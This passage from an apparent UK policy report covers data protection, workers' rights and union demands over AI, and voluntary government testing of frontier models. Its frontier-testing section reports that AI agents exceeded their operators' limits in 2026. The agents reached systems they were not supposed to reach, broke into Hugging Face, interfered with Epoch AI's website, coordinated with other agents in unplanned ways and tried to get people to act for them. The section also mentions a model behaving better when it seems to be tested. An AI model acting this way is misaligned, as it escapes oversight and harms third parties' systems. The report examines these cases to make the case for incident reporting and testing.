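Events at UK Biobank, which holds medical and genetic data on half a million volunteers, suggest that it often isn't. Clifford had praised Biobank's achievements as something for the National Data Library to build on. In March 2026, the Guardian found that researchers had posted volunteers' hospital records online, and it managed to identify individuals. *Wes Streeting's final Bill* and other medConfidential posts that spring describe the discovery in April that Biobank data was for sale on e-commerce sites. Biobank called the data "de-identified" but referred itself to the Information Commissioner.

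A rough calculation shows how someone could recognise a person in such data. The records for sale included sex, month and year of birth, and the date of any cancer diagnosis. If half a million people's births were spread evenly over 30 years, about 700 of them would share the same sex and month and year of birth. Suppose 70 of those had been diagnosed with cancer over ten years. Someone who also knew the month of a colleague's diagnosis would find, on average, fewer than one other match, and could then easily read the rest of the colleague's record.

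The Biobank leak is good evidence about security but not about consent, because the volunteers had agreed to let researchers use their medical records. The group's complaint about consent concerns GP data that the NHS collected during the pandemic. The group says patients were promised that this data would be used only for pandemic research, but that ministers later allowed Biobank to have its volunteers' records for other work. It expects the National Data Library to follow the same standards.

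Sam Smith of medConfidential raised a related problem with Foresight, an AI model that researchers trained on NHS records for Covid-19 research. He said the model "almost certainly has patient data embedded in it", according to DESIblitz. If he is right, patients who opt out after training may be too late, because deleting a record from a database is much easier than removing its influence from a model.

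By 2026 the argument had moved to the government's Health Bill, which would create a single record for each patient. medConfidential read the bill as giving patients no way to opt out and letting the health secretary disclose information after deciding that it was "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The group calls this the "Single Palantir Record", after the American company that supplies the NHS's main data platform. The nickname conflates who supplies the software with what the law allows. There is also a good case for one shared record in treatment, because a doctor in an emergency department needs to know about a patient's allergies. The objection is much stronger for uses unrelated to the patient's own care.

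The government responds that only approved users will get data for research, without patients' names, and that this will "never mean compromising on patient privacy". Understanding Patient Data reported in August 2025 that ministers had also announced a reform of the opt-out. In *10 Year Plan for England’s NHS*, medConfidential predicted that opting out would soon do less than it does now. The Health Bill has since reached the House of Lords, so Parliament can still add an opt-out.

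### Adoption before redress

The ODI pointed out that Clifford did not mention the Data (Use and Access) Bill, although Parliament was already debating it. The omission was surprising because the bill would change people's rights to challenge automated decisions just as he wanted the government to use more AI.

Digital-rights groups had opposed the bill since its publication in 2024. Carlo found a passage in the government's own human rights memorandum accepting that the bill increased the risks to privacy and the risk of discrimination. By her account, the memorandum called these risks "justifiable" if they helped "the economic wellbeing of the country". This is stronger evidence than anything in the action plan that ministers traded protection for growth, though they had introduced the bill before the plan existed.

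Open Rights Group warned in *Hands Off Our Data* that people could lose the right to have a human review automated decisions. The Act that Parliament passed in 2025 kept that right, though only for decisions made entirely by software.

Open Rights Group argues that a court ruling against one AI system does not deal with wider faults in the technology. When a court ruled against South Wales Police, for example, it did not test whether another force's software was biased. A person who suspects discrimination by recruitment software may also have to choose between the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and an employment tribunal, without knowing how the software works.

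The Ada Lovelace Institute's ombudsman would have given people like this a single place to complain and shown regulators which harms were becoming common. When the institute proposed a pilot in 2023, it noted that regulators were planning a joint advice service for businesses using AI but nothing equivalent for the public.

On launch day, the Information Commissioner's Office published its *Statement in response to AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Stephen Almond said that data protection was essential if people were to trust AI, and that his office would help organisations innovate while upholding people's rights. The practical help he mentioned was guidance and a sandbox, both mainly for organisations.

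The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted more protection before AI harmed anyone. Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned in January 2025 that the government would have to work hard to keep the public's confidence (ITPro, *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs*, 2025). In June she said that AI deployment often outpaces "our ability to govern it effectively" (New Statesman, *The deployment of AI often outpaces our ability to govern it effectively*, 2025). In December her colleague Imogen Parker argued that AI should be "safe before sale", citing research on public opinion and Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation (Parker, *Great (public) expectations*, 2025).

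Checks before sale would be particularly useful in medicine, where an ombudsman's help may come too late. But a hospital first needs a reliable way to compare products. Digital Health's *Translating the AI Opportunities Action Plan into patient benefits* says buyers and the public both needed transparent benchmarking, which was still missing.

### Did frontier risk crowd out present harm?

Some critics thought ministers had come to use "safety" to mean protection from extreme risks. They were partly right. The one new AI safety law that DSIT promised alongside the plan was about "critical risks" from the most powerful models, and Kyle soon told AISI not to focus on bias. But in his own text, Clifford also wanted better assurance of ordinary AI products and more grants for research on "systemic" safety.

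In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for an "expansive" definition of safety that covered both kinds of harm. Supporters of the plan wanted less emphasis on safety. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti (2025) welcomed the plan in *UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway* and listed "an excessive focus on AI safety" among Britain's earlier mistakes.

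By the autumn of 2026, the choice between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm looked sharper, and Breese described legislators as caught between the two. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese compared this with harms that had already occurred, including damage to people's mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting.

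If the focus on frontier risk did displace work on present harms, it probably did so through money and official attention. AISI received far more than the funding DSIT cited for regulators, but nobody has shown that regulators would have got the money if AISI had not. The argument is weaker still for legislation, because ministers never introduced the frontier bill, so it took up no time in Parliament. Ministers loosened the rules on automated decisions for economic reasons.

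The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that solutions to both existing harms and "existential" risks would probably come from "the same institutional capabilities". It wanted developers of general-purpose models to report to the authorities, and regulators to have stronger powers to demand information. An official with those powers could ask a company whether its model helps people make weapons and whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. Answering the two questions would still require different experts, and ministers would have to decide how many of each to pay for.

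*Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the centre-left think tank IPPR, also declined to choose between the two. It accepted that AI would be "utterly transformative", but argued that governments could still steer it towards the public interest and that they had not explained what success would look like.

Narayan answered both camps at Labour's conference in autumn 2026. According to Breese, he claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence (AI that could surpass human control) because the country lacked the necessary power and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

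By October 2026 the minister was presenting copyright law as a protection against superintelligence, but Clifford had wanted to change that law. Two days after the plan came out, a coalition of creators objected to Clifford's proposal to make the rules as competitive as the EU's and asked ministers to keep open the option of enforcing existing law, according to AOP's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Warns Against Mirroring EU Approach* (2025).

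Breese also quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers who train a model in Britain on unlicensed work risk being sued by the copyright owners, but they can buy licences or train the model abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law therefore cannot keep a dangerous foreign model out of the country, and it does not help a claimant whom software has wrongly flagged for fraud.

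## What did trade unions ask for, and what did they get?

Unions wanted a law that would make employers consult staff before using AI to manage them, explain the AI's decisions and let a person review those decisions. By early December 2026 they had a restored training fund and seats on advisory bodies, but no such law. Labour had promised before the 2024 election to make employers negotiate over workplace surveillance, but ministers were still deciding whether to do so.

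### What the plan offered workers

Clifford dealt with workers mainly in recommendation 19, on skills. In the text DSIT published, he wrote that AI would replace some jobs, augment many and create an unknown number. He called for "sufficient opportunities for workers to reskill" and cited Singapore's national online platform for AI training as a model.

Retraining helps people who lose their jobs more than people who keep them but come under algorithmic management, where software sets shifts, measures pace and recommends who gets a warning. Clifford proposed no new rights for workers managed this way.

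In the government response, DSIT agreed to recommendation 19 and said unions would help assess the country's need for AI skills, which gave them a say over training but not over how employers use AI. Unions and experts warned of a "race to the bottom" if workers had no say, according to the Morning Star's *Starmer's AI bid risks a 'race to the bottom for workers'* (2025). Sharon Graham, the leader of Unite, said the introduction of AI must be "something that happens with workers", HR Magazine's *Unite calls for workers to influence AI rollout* reported.

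### The TUC's draft law

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 unions with 5.3 million members, had already prepared an alternative. Its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) is a nearly complete draft law written by two employment lawyers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters. The project's advisory committee included techUK and the professional body for personnel managers, as well as unions.

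The bill covers any decision that an AI system makes or supports about an employee, worker or jobseeker. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. Decisions on recruitment, pay, hours, performance, discipline and dismissal all count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise.

Suppose a parcel company that recognises a union wants software to score its drivers on speed and recommend who should get a warning. Under the bill, this would happen:

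1. The company writes a risk assessment. It covers the system's purpose, logic and data, how the company will check its accuracy, and the risks to drivers' rights.
2. At least a month before using the software, the company discusses the assessment with its drivers and consults the union, aiming for agreement. It repeats all this every year.
3. The software recommends a warning for one driver, and her manager issues it. She can ask for a written explanation, normally within 28 days.
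4. She can also ask for a trained person with the power to change the decision to reconsider it. That person might discover that the software had ignored how many flats without lifts were on her route.
5. If the company neglects any of these duties, she can go to an employment tribunal, where the company must prove that it complied.

The third and fourth steps would help the driver most, because existing rights to contest automated decisions probably wouldn't cover a warning her manager issued.

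Under other clauses, a dismissal would be automatically unfair if the main reason for it was unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision. In discrimination claims, an employer would have to show that its AI had not discriminated, but would have a defence if it had bought the system from someone else, audited it and taken precautions. Unions could ask employers for anonymised copies of the data collected on their members for AI decisions.

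The bill has weaknesses from a worker's point of view. The company in the example must seek the union's agreement but can go ahead without it. It can also withhold an explanation that is not "reasonably practicable" to give, which might excuse employers with the most opaque software.

Employers could object that the bill covers too much. Ministers could exempt firms with fewer than ten employees, but a firm with 12 that let a recruitment site rank its applicants might still have to write an assessment, consult its staff for a month and review the system every year. The TUC did make one concession to innovators, a clause suspending parts of the law inside regulatory sandboxes, an idea that would have been familiar to Clifford.

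### What unions wanted after the plan

In August 2025 the TUC made the draft bill part of a wider strategy, which it summarised for a committee of MPs in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. It wanted a legal right to bargain over new technology, more spending by employers on training, and worker-elected directors in a third of the board seats at companies with more than 250 employees. It also wanted workers to help govern the bodies that fund research, including UK Research and Innovation, which the TUC said received £25 billion of public money between 2022 and 2025.

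Survation polled 2,605 UK adults online for the TUC in July 2025, according to TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh branch. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 51% were concerned about "the impact of AI on their jobs", rising to 62% of younger workers. That phrase could cover anything from redundancy to having to learn new software, so the poll is evidence of unease but not of support for the draft bill.

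There is some evidence that young people have reason to worry. The TUC cited a 2025 study from King's College London, which found that firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5% on average. Junior jobs fell by 5.8%, while average pay in those firms rose by more than £1,300. Part of that rise could be due to having fewer low-paid juniors in the average. If a firm has ten juniors on £25,000 and ten seniors on £50,000, losing one junior raises average pay by about £660, even if nobody's pay changes.

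The TUC's best example of algorithmic management is Uber. It cited Oxford University research showing that after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, although passengers paid more per trip. Under the draft bill, a driver who counted as a worker could demand an explanation of a decision about pay, but the company could keep the cut once it had explained it. A right to bargain over the algorithm would be more useful to these drivers.

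Individual unions had different priorities:

- **Prospect**, which represents professionals and specialists, has worked with the government on AI and jobs. In its 2020 survey of 7,500 members, quoted in the TUC's *Make Work Pay*, more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. That survey predates today's AI tools.
- **PCS**, the largest civil-service union, was more worried about job cuts. Its president, Laidlaw (2026), in *The challenge of AI*, wrote that decisions affecting workers should stay "in human hands" and that nobody should use AI to justify redundancies. The union's 2026 conference told its leaders to negotiate an agreement on AI. Official claims about the time AI saves civil servants make that fear easy to understand, since a department could use the time to improve its services or to employ fewer people.
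- **The Communication Workers Union** concentrated on surveillance. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) blames monitoring in postal, telecoms, technology and finance jobs for stress, sickness absence and staff leaving.
- **Community**, a union with 40,000 members, was the most welcoming. It joined a Google pilot to teach its members AI skills and believed that AI could make their jobs "more rewarding", according to Google's *Community Union is bringing AI’s benefits to the nation’s workers*. Google, of course, sells the tools.

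### Creative workers and copyright

Creative workers complained that developers were training AI on their work without permission. In recommendation 24, Clifford wanted Britain to match EU rules that broadly let developers copy works for commercial AI training if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out.

This puts the burden of objecting on the creator. An illustrator can mark the pictures on her own website as off limits, but she may not know about copies that clients and fans have posted elsewhere. Creative unions wanted developers to get permission first.

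They also said that members were already losing income. The TUC cited a survey of 10,000 creative workers in which 32% of illustrators reported losing commissions or having projects cancelled because of generative AI, and 86% of authors said it had reduced their earnings. These figures are self-reported, and an illustrator often can't know why a client stopped offering work. Stricter rules on training data would also not stop a client from using a model whose maker had paid for that data.

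Recommendation 24 was an exception in the government response because DSIT did not agree to it, writing only that it had "launched a consultation". The actors' union Equity and four other creators' organisations published a joint report on AI in January 2026. That June, John McDonnell, an MP who works with the National Union of Journalists, told a meeting of freelance journalists in Parliament that "we're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026).

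By the autumn, Narayan was citing copyright law as an obstacle to training a frontier model in Britain. Creative unions had therefore avoided the looser rules they feared for the time being, but had not won new protection.

### Which demands did ministers meet?

| Demand | Position in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the Union Learning Fund | The chancellor has announced its return | Met |
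| A union role in policy on AI and jobs | Seats on advisory bodies | Partly met |
| Bargaining rights over new technology | Stronger bargaining rights in general, but no specific right on AI | Partly met |
| Protect creative work from unauthorised AI training | No looser rules, but no new protection | Partly met |
| Negotiation before employers introduce monitoring | Consultation closed, with no decision | Promised but not delivered |
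| Pass the TUC's draft bill | No such government bill | Refused in practice |

The unions' clearest success is a promise to restore the Union Learning Fund, which paid for training through unions. According to the TUC (2026), the chancellor promised on 28 September 2026 to bring the fund back at the level it would have reached if the Conservatives had not scrapped it six years earlier. The TUC had asked for this in its AI strategy, although the fund supports many kinds of training.

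The value of unions' new role in policy is harder to judge. In January 2026 the government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to study AI's effects on jobs and advise on when new policies are needed. Prospect's leader, Mike Clancy, joined its expert panel (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had recommended such a unit a year earlier, so unions can't claim all the credit.

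The unit could give ministers earlier warning of job losses, but it has only an advisory role. In June the government was still gathering basic evidence, asking businesses for data on how AI was changing their workforces (CMS, *AI and the workforce*, 2026). That month ministers also announced an Early Careers Alliance, with Clancy as co-chair, and £20 million to help young people into work. The TUC called the announcements "tentative first steps" (Morning Star, *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*). The GMB (2026), a large union, warned that too few pro-worker measures in industrial policy would put more decent jobs at risk.

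The Employment Rights Act 2025 was Labour's main reform of workers' rights, and the TUC accepts that it strengthened collective bargaining. But the Act left out Labour's promise on surveillance, as Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* points out. Parliament also moved away from the TUC's position that year by loosening the rules on automated decisions.

### The promise on workplace monitoring

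Labour had promised that employers proposing to introduce surveillance technology would, "at a minimum", have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives, with the aim of reaching agreement. Lord Leong, a minister, repeated the commitment to consultation and negotiation in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025).

The government did not consult on how to carry out the commitment until July 2026. The employment law firm Littler called the consultation the first significant step towards delivering it, but by then the commitment had weakened. In the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), ministers asked whether they needed to intervene at all, and wrote that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem.

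Part of their difficulty was that nobody knows how common monitoring is. Estimates in the consultation paper range from 20% to 85%, depending partly on what counts as monitoring. Ministers cited a 2025 survey in which managers at one in three organisations said they monitored employees' digital activity. The figure for 2023 was one in five employers, but it came from a different survey.

Ministers offered three possible measures, alone or in combination. The weakest was guidance, which employers could ignore. The second was a statutory code of practice, which tribunals would take into account in existing types of claim. For example, a tribunal could add up to £2,500 to a call-centre worker's £10,000 award for unfair dismissal if her employer had unreasonably ignored the code. A colleague whose employer watched him by webcam all day but did not dismiss him could not bring a claim solely for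 breach of the code.

The third was a legal duty on employers to consult and negotiate. Ministers thought it would do the most to give workers a say, but could burden small firms and be hard to apply to software that changes with every update. Employers would not have to reach agreement, so unions would have influence but no veto, much as they would under the consultation clauses in the TUC's bill.

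The consultation closed on 30 September. *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) reported that in November TUC Cymru was still complaining that employers often excluded workers from discussions about AI, though TUC Cymru's report drew on a workshop with only 20 union representatives. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) described growing fears that employers were too ready to mine their staff's personal information. Of the three measures, only the legal duty would fulfil Labour's original promise.

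## Is voluntary testing of frontier models enough?

AISI tests many frontier models before release, but only because their makers choose to share them (known as voluntary access). Its tests have led companies to fix weaknesses. But companies have sometimes shared models late or not at all. Checks on finished models also largely miss incidents that happen during development and testing, as the most publicised ones of summer 2026 did.

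### What companies share with AISI

AISI's researchers normally test an unreleased model while it stays on the company's own computers. How much they learn depends on what else the company gives them. A version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests is valuable. If the ordinary version refuses to discuss a pathogen, the testers can't tell how much information it could give a criminal who found a way round the refusals. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions like this, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards.

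Timing can matter as much. Suppose a company gives AISI a model ten working days before launch. The testers take eight days to find that a safeguard fails and write up the problem. The company then has two days to repair it, and AISI has no time to check whether the repair works. With six weeks, AISI could test the model, wait for a repair and test it again.

AISI cannot block a release. It can warn the company and ministers, and it could in principle publish its findings to put pressure on a company that ignored them. Publishing would be risky, though, because AISI needs the same company's permission to test its next model.

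### When access worked and when it didn't

In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. In 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them had led to fixes. No law required OpenAI to accept the help, but the only public account of which reports led to changes comes from OpenAI itself.

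Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in May 2024, six months after the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to pre-release testing, the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee's chair at the time, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to a press notice carried by Wired-Gov. This would have been a mild remedy, since companies could still have refused, but customers and MPs would have known which ones did.

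The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking commitments that AI companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that AISI had tested the model. TIME reported that AISI had received the model only after its release.

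Both accounts can be true, because AISI can test a model after the public already has access to it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risks, but they had no deadline for giving AISI a model. Google could therefore dispute that it had broken the commitments. A legal duty would have needed to specify whether an "experimental" release counts as a release.

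Access became less secure in 2026, when Anthropic reportedly withheld a model and the US government temporarily asked American developers not to share theirs. A company's willingness to cooperate isn't always enough, because its own government may object.

Companies can also limit what the public learns from outside tests. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, said at the prime minister's hearing on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he published. Some redactions may protect trade secrets or stop attackers learning about weaknesses, but outsiders can't easily judge whether these did.

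In these cases, access has failed in several ways, and the public usually finds out from journalists or MPs. The cases don't show how often access fails, because nobody has published a full list of the models AISI asked for and those it received.

### The summer 2026 incidents

Ministers gave their fullest account of the summer's events in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). AI agents working on tasks people had set them took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported cases. Agents reached real computer systems they were not supposed to reach, and some communicated with other agents in ways nobody had planned. In a few cases, agents tried to get people to act for them.

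The agents had worked for hours or days with little human involvement. All the incidents arose in environments for testing or developing models, and operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards in some of these environments to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were in one after they reached the real internet.

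In AISI's case, researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access. When the institute detected the incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then began tightening limits on internet access, monitoring its evaluations in real time and strengthening the barriers around the models it tests.

Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He meant the security measures the National Cyber Security Centre already recommended for keeping agents within their limits. If he is right, the incidents show that skilled organisations left out precautions they could have taken, not that these agents were impossible to contain.

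The existence of a known remedy is reassuring about the technology, but two leading companies and the government's own experts had not fully applied it, which weakens the case for voluntary safety. A compulsory standard can reduce this kind of failure, whereas a law may achieve little against a danger with no known remedy. AISI's incident also means that a duty covering only commercial developers would be too narrow, because anyone who runs powerful agents for testing could cause the same harm.

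Better pre-release testing would not have prevented most of this. A developer may use a model for months to write software or help with research before offering it to customers, and AISI's own case happened during testing. Before release, safeguards depend on how securely the operator runs the model and how closely people watch it.

Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Meeting those standards was not enough to protect them, so the precautions taken by whoever runs the agents matter more.

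### The case for legal duties

Three days before Narayan's statement, Chi Onwurah wrote to him for the House of Commons science committee to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked what rules there were for reporting incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data.

Many safety researchers think such rules are inadequate even where they exist. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that people learned about the summer's incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the organisations that agents had broken into. California has a reporting law, but state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet its threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose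 rules do not require an independent investigation.

GovAI's evidence supports legal duties, but it also shows how they can fail. A British law with a threshold like California's might also have excluded this incident. The law would need to cover near misses, in which an agent gets past its controls but does little damage, and give someone the power to investigate. Otherwise companies would comply without anyone learning much more than they do now.

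The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been calling for a British system of incident reporting since 2024. Reporting would also make the crisis powers that the Centre found missing in 2025 more useful, because ministers can't respond to an emergency that a company hasn't told them about.

ControlAI, a campaign group, is more concerned with superintelligence. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers, under a tenth of Parliament's members, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, the Guardian reported. In a Commons debate the same month, the MP Iqbal Mohamed said that AI tools had no equivalent to the enforcement used for services provided by people, which auditors can check, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). He described himself as a fan of innovation but opposed "progress at any cost".

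Peers made a similar case in June 2026. One told the Lords that regulation was "not antithetical to growth" and that ministers had hesitated to do for AI safety what they were doing for cyber security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker thought this was partly because private companies develop AI, whereas governments had developed early nuclear technology in their own laboratories.

Some parliamentarians want to go much further than testing. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham in September 2026 to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government said this was not the right approach. Compulsory testing requires much less agreement about the future than a ban does, because someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible may still want to know whether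 a new model can help a novice attack a hospital.

### Ten gaps in the law

On 13 October, Byrne's committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth*.

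In that report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that, under voluntary arrangements, nobody can be sure that testers will see a new model before its release or that companies will disclose incidents. Nor is there any assurance that something will be done if a company and the public authorities disagree about a model's safety. The report identifies ten gaps, which cover the whole life of a model. The last column of this table gives an example of a rule that could fill each one.

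| Stage | Gap | A rule that could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Ministers set limits on risk, with Parliament's approval |
| Before release | No statutory power to obtain access to models | Developers give official testers each new frontier model a fixed time before launch |
| Before release | No independent verification of safety claims | Outside experts repeat a sample of the developer's tests |
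| Before release | Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Developers meet minimum security standards, and inspectors check |
| Before release | No evidence of safety required | Developers submit a written case that the model is safe enough |
| At release | No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator can order a delay, and the company can appeal |
| At release | Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Open-weight models face stricter tests before publication |
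| After harm | No compulsory incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents and near misses by a deadline |
| After harm | Inadequate liability and redress | Developers cannot use contracts to pass all liability to customers |
| After harm | Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employers cannot punish staff for reporting a danger |

Half the gaps arise before release, when harm is easiest to prevent. Whistleblower protection also matters at this stage, since an employee may know that a test went badly.

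Several of the rules would achieve little alone. Suppose AISI had a legal right to test a model and found that it gave useful help with a biological weapon. Without an agreed threshold, the company could say the help was too slight to matter. If no regulator had the power to halt deployment, the company could release the model even if it accepted the finding. And if the company had already published the weights, halting deployment would be too late, because other people would have copies.

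Setting the threshold would probably be the hardest part. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Two competent testers could also disagree about how much a model helps, because that depends on the user's skill. Incident reporting needs less agreement, since a developer can report that an agent reached a system without permission before anyone has settled how dangerous that was.

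The MPs did not think any single law would be enough. They suggested five approaches that might have to be combined: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Under a general duty, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that no rule mentioned a particular hazard. But courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable in a field where experts disagree.

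The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It had also objected to developers passing on liability.

### Why AISI might not be the right enforcer

*Guardrails for growth* describes AISI as "not a regulator" and credits its success to voluntary cooperation and access to talented people, both of which the MPs want to protect. They also think a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a good reason to give enforcement to a separate regulator and leave AISI as a scientific body.

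AISI could test the model and report its findings. The regulator would then decide whether they showed a breach of the rules and how to respond. The company could appeal against that decision without attacking the scientists, and AISI's researchers would not have to spend time preparing prosecutions.

Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes to prevent more of them and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. The separation would be less complete for AI. If AISI's findings could lead to a ban on a product, the company might become guarded with AISI too, even if a different body issued the ban.

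### The intelligence chief's request

At the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She said the dangers her service tracks include AI that could speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons and help people attack critical infrastructure.

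Blaise Metreweli's speech was mainly about war and the loss of trust between countries. In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (2026), she warned that increasingly autonomous tools could make states more likely to misunderstand each other. She also wanted Britain and China to agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting. *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (Europeans TODAY, 2026) explains that a test can flag a weakness before the public encounters it, while a hotline lets officials compare what they know once an incident has begun. Metreweli announced no agreement with China or with AI companies.

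She argued for testing early because "released models cannot be recalled". This is literally true of open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, although it can't undo any harm it has already done.

Metreweli wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety checks are for aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter. The law requires those checks, and a manufacturer's own judgment that a new medicine is safe is not enough to let it be sold. But she seems to have addressed her request to developers, so she may not have been asking for a British law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out compulsory testing the next day.

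She also compared AISI's annual £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, of which it is about 0.004%. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the larger sum presumably pays for chips and data centres, and the cost of testing a model doesn't have to rise with the cost of running it for millions of customers. Even so, a company could probably afford far more testing than AISI can provide.

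### What compulsion might cost

The government has a serious case for voluntary access, because a company that trusts AISI may share more than any law would require, such as an unfinished safeguard or a result its own staff don't understand. Suppose an engineer notices that a new model behaves better when it seems to detect that it is being tested. She might mention this to an AISI researcher during a friendly call. If the remark could lead to a fine, her company's lawyers would want to review it first, and AISI might not hear about it until after the launch, if at all.

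Voluntary testing can also adapt quickly, because AISI can design a new test as soon as a model shows a new ability, while ministers might need months to amend regulations. Some of AISI's scientists might also leave if their job became checking paperwork. The committee's own account of AISI's success gives these points some support.

In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that laws are worth little without expert institutions. His example was child labour in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws against it achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

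The example also counts against voluntary access, because Parliament gave those inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has the expertise that Narayan values, but it needs developers' permission to test their models.

Another argument is that companies will be open without a law. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, an essay by a consultant (Neely, 2026), gives the example of Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI. In October 2026, agents it was testing repeatedly interfered with the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published frank accounts, though nobody had required them to. Neely compares this with shipping and electrical goods, where insurers paid for safety checks decades before governments made rules.

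Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He thinks they stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. That pressure is missing when a model misbehaves on its developer's own computers and no outsider notices, so the example provides little evidence about the incidents that are easiest to hide.

Some developers now seem to want more than voluntary arrangements. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that people in leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Competition helps explain the developers' position, because a company that delays a launch for six weeks of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas a common rule would delay both.

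The need to preserve trust is a much stronger argument against fines and bans than against a basic duty to give access. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to each frontier model several weeks before release and to report serious incidents, while leaving AISI free to choose its tests. Companies could still share more than the minimum. Confidential reporting could protect the engineer in the example if the company had met its basic duties.

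Such a law would not have stopped the summer's incidents unless it also covered security during development. But it would have settled when AISI should receive Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AISI could have criticised one model without worrying about access to the next. Most of the developers are abroad, though, and Reynolds feared they might respond by keeping their models out of Britain.

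## Can Britain regulate frontier AI companies and still be their best partner?

Britain can probably regulate frontier AI companies and still be their best partner if its rules require roughly what the companies already do for Britain or for other governments. In 2026 Britain lost access to some foreign models because the American government intervened, even though Britain had passed no testing law. Clifford had hoped that Britain could gain influence over AI by helping the companies that make it, but that help gave Britain little protection when Washington wanted something else.

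### The bargain in recommendation 50

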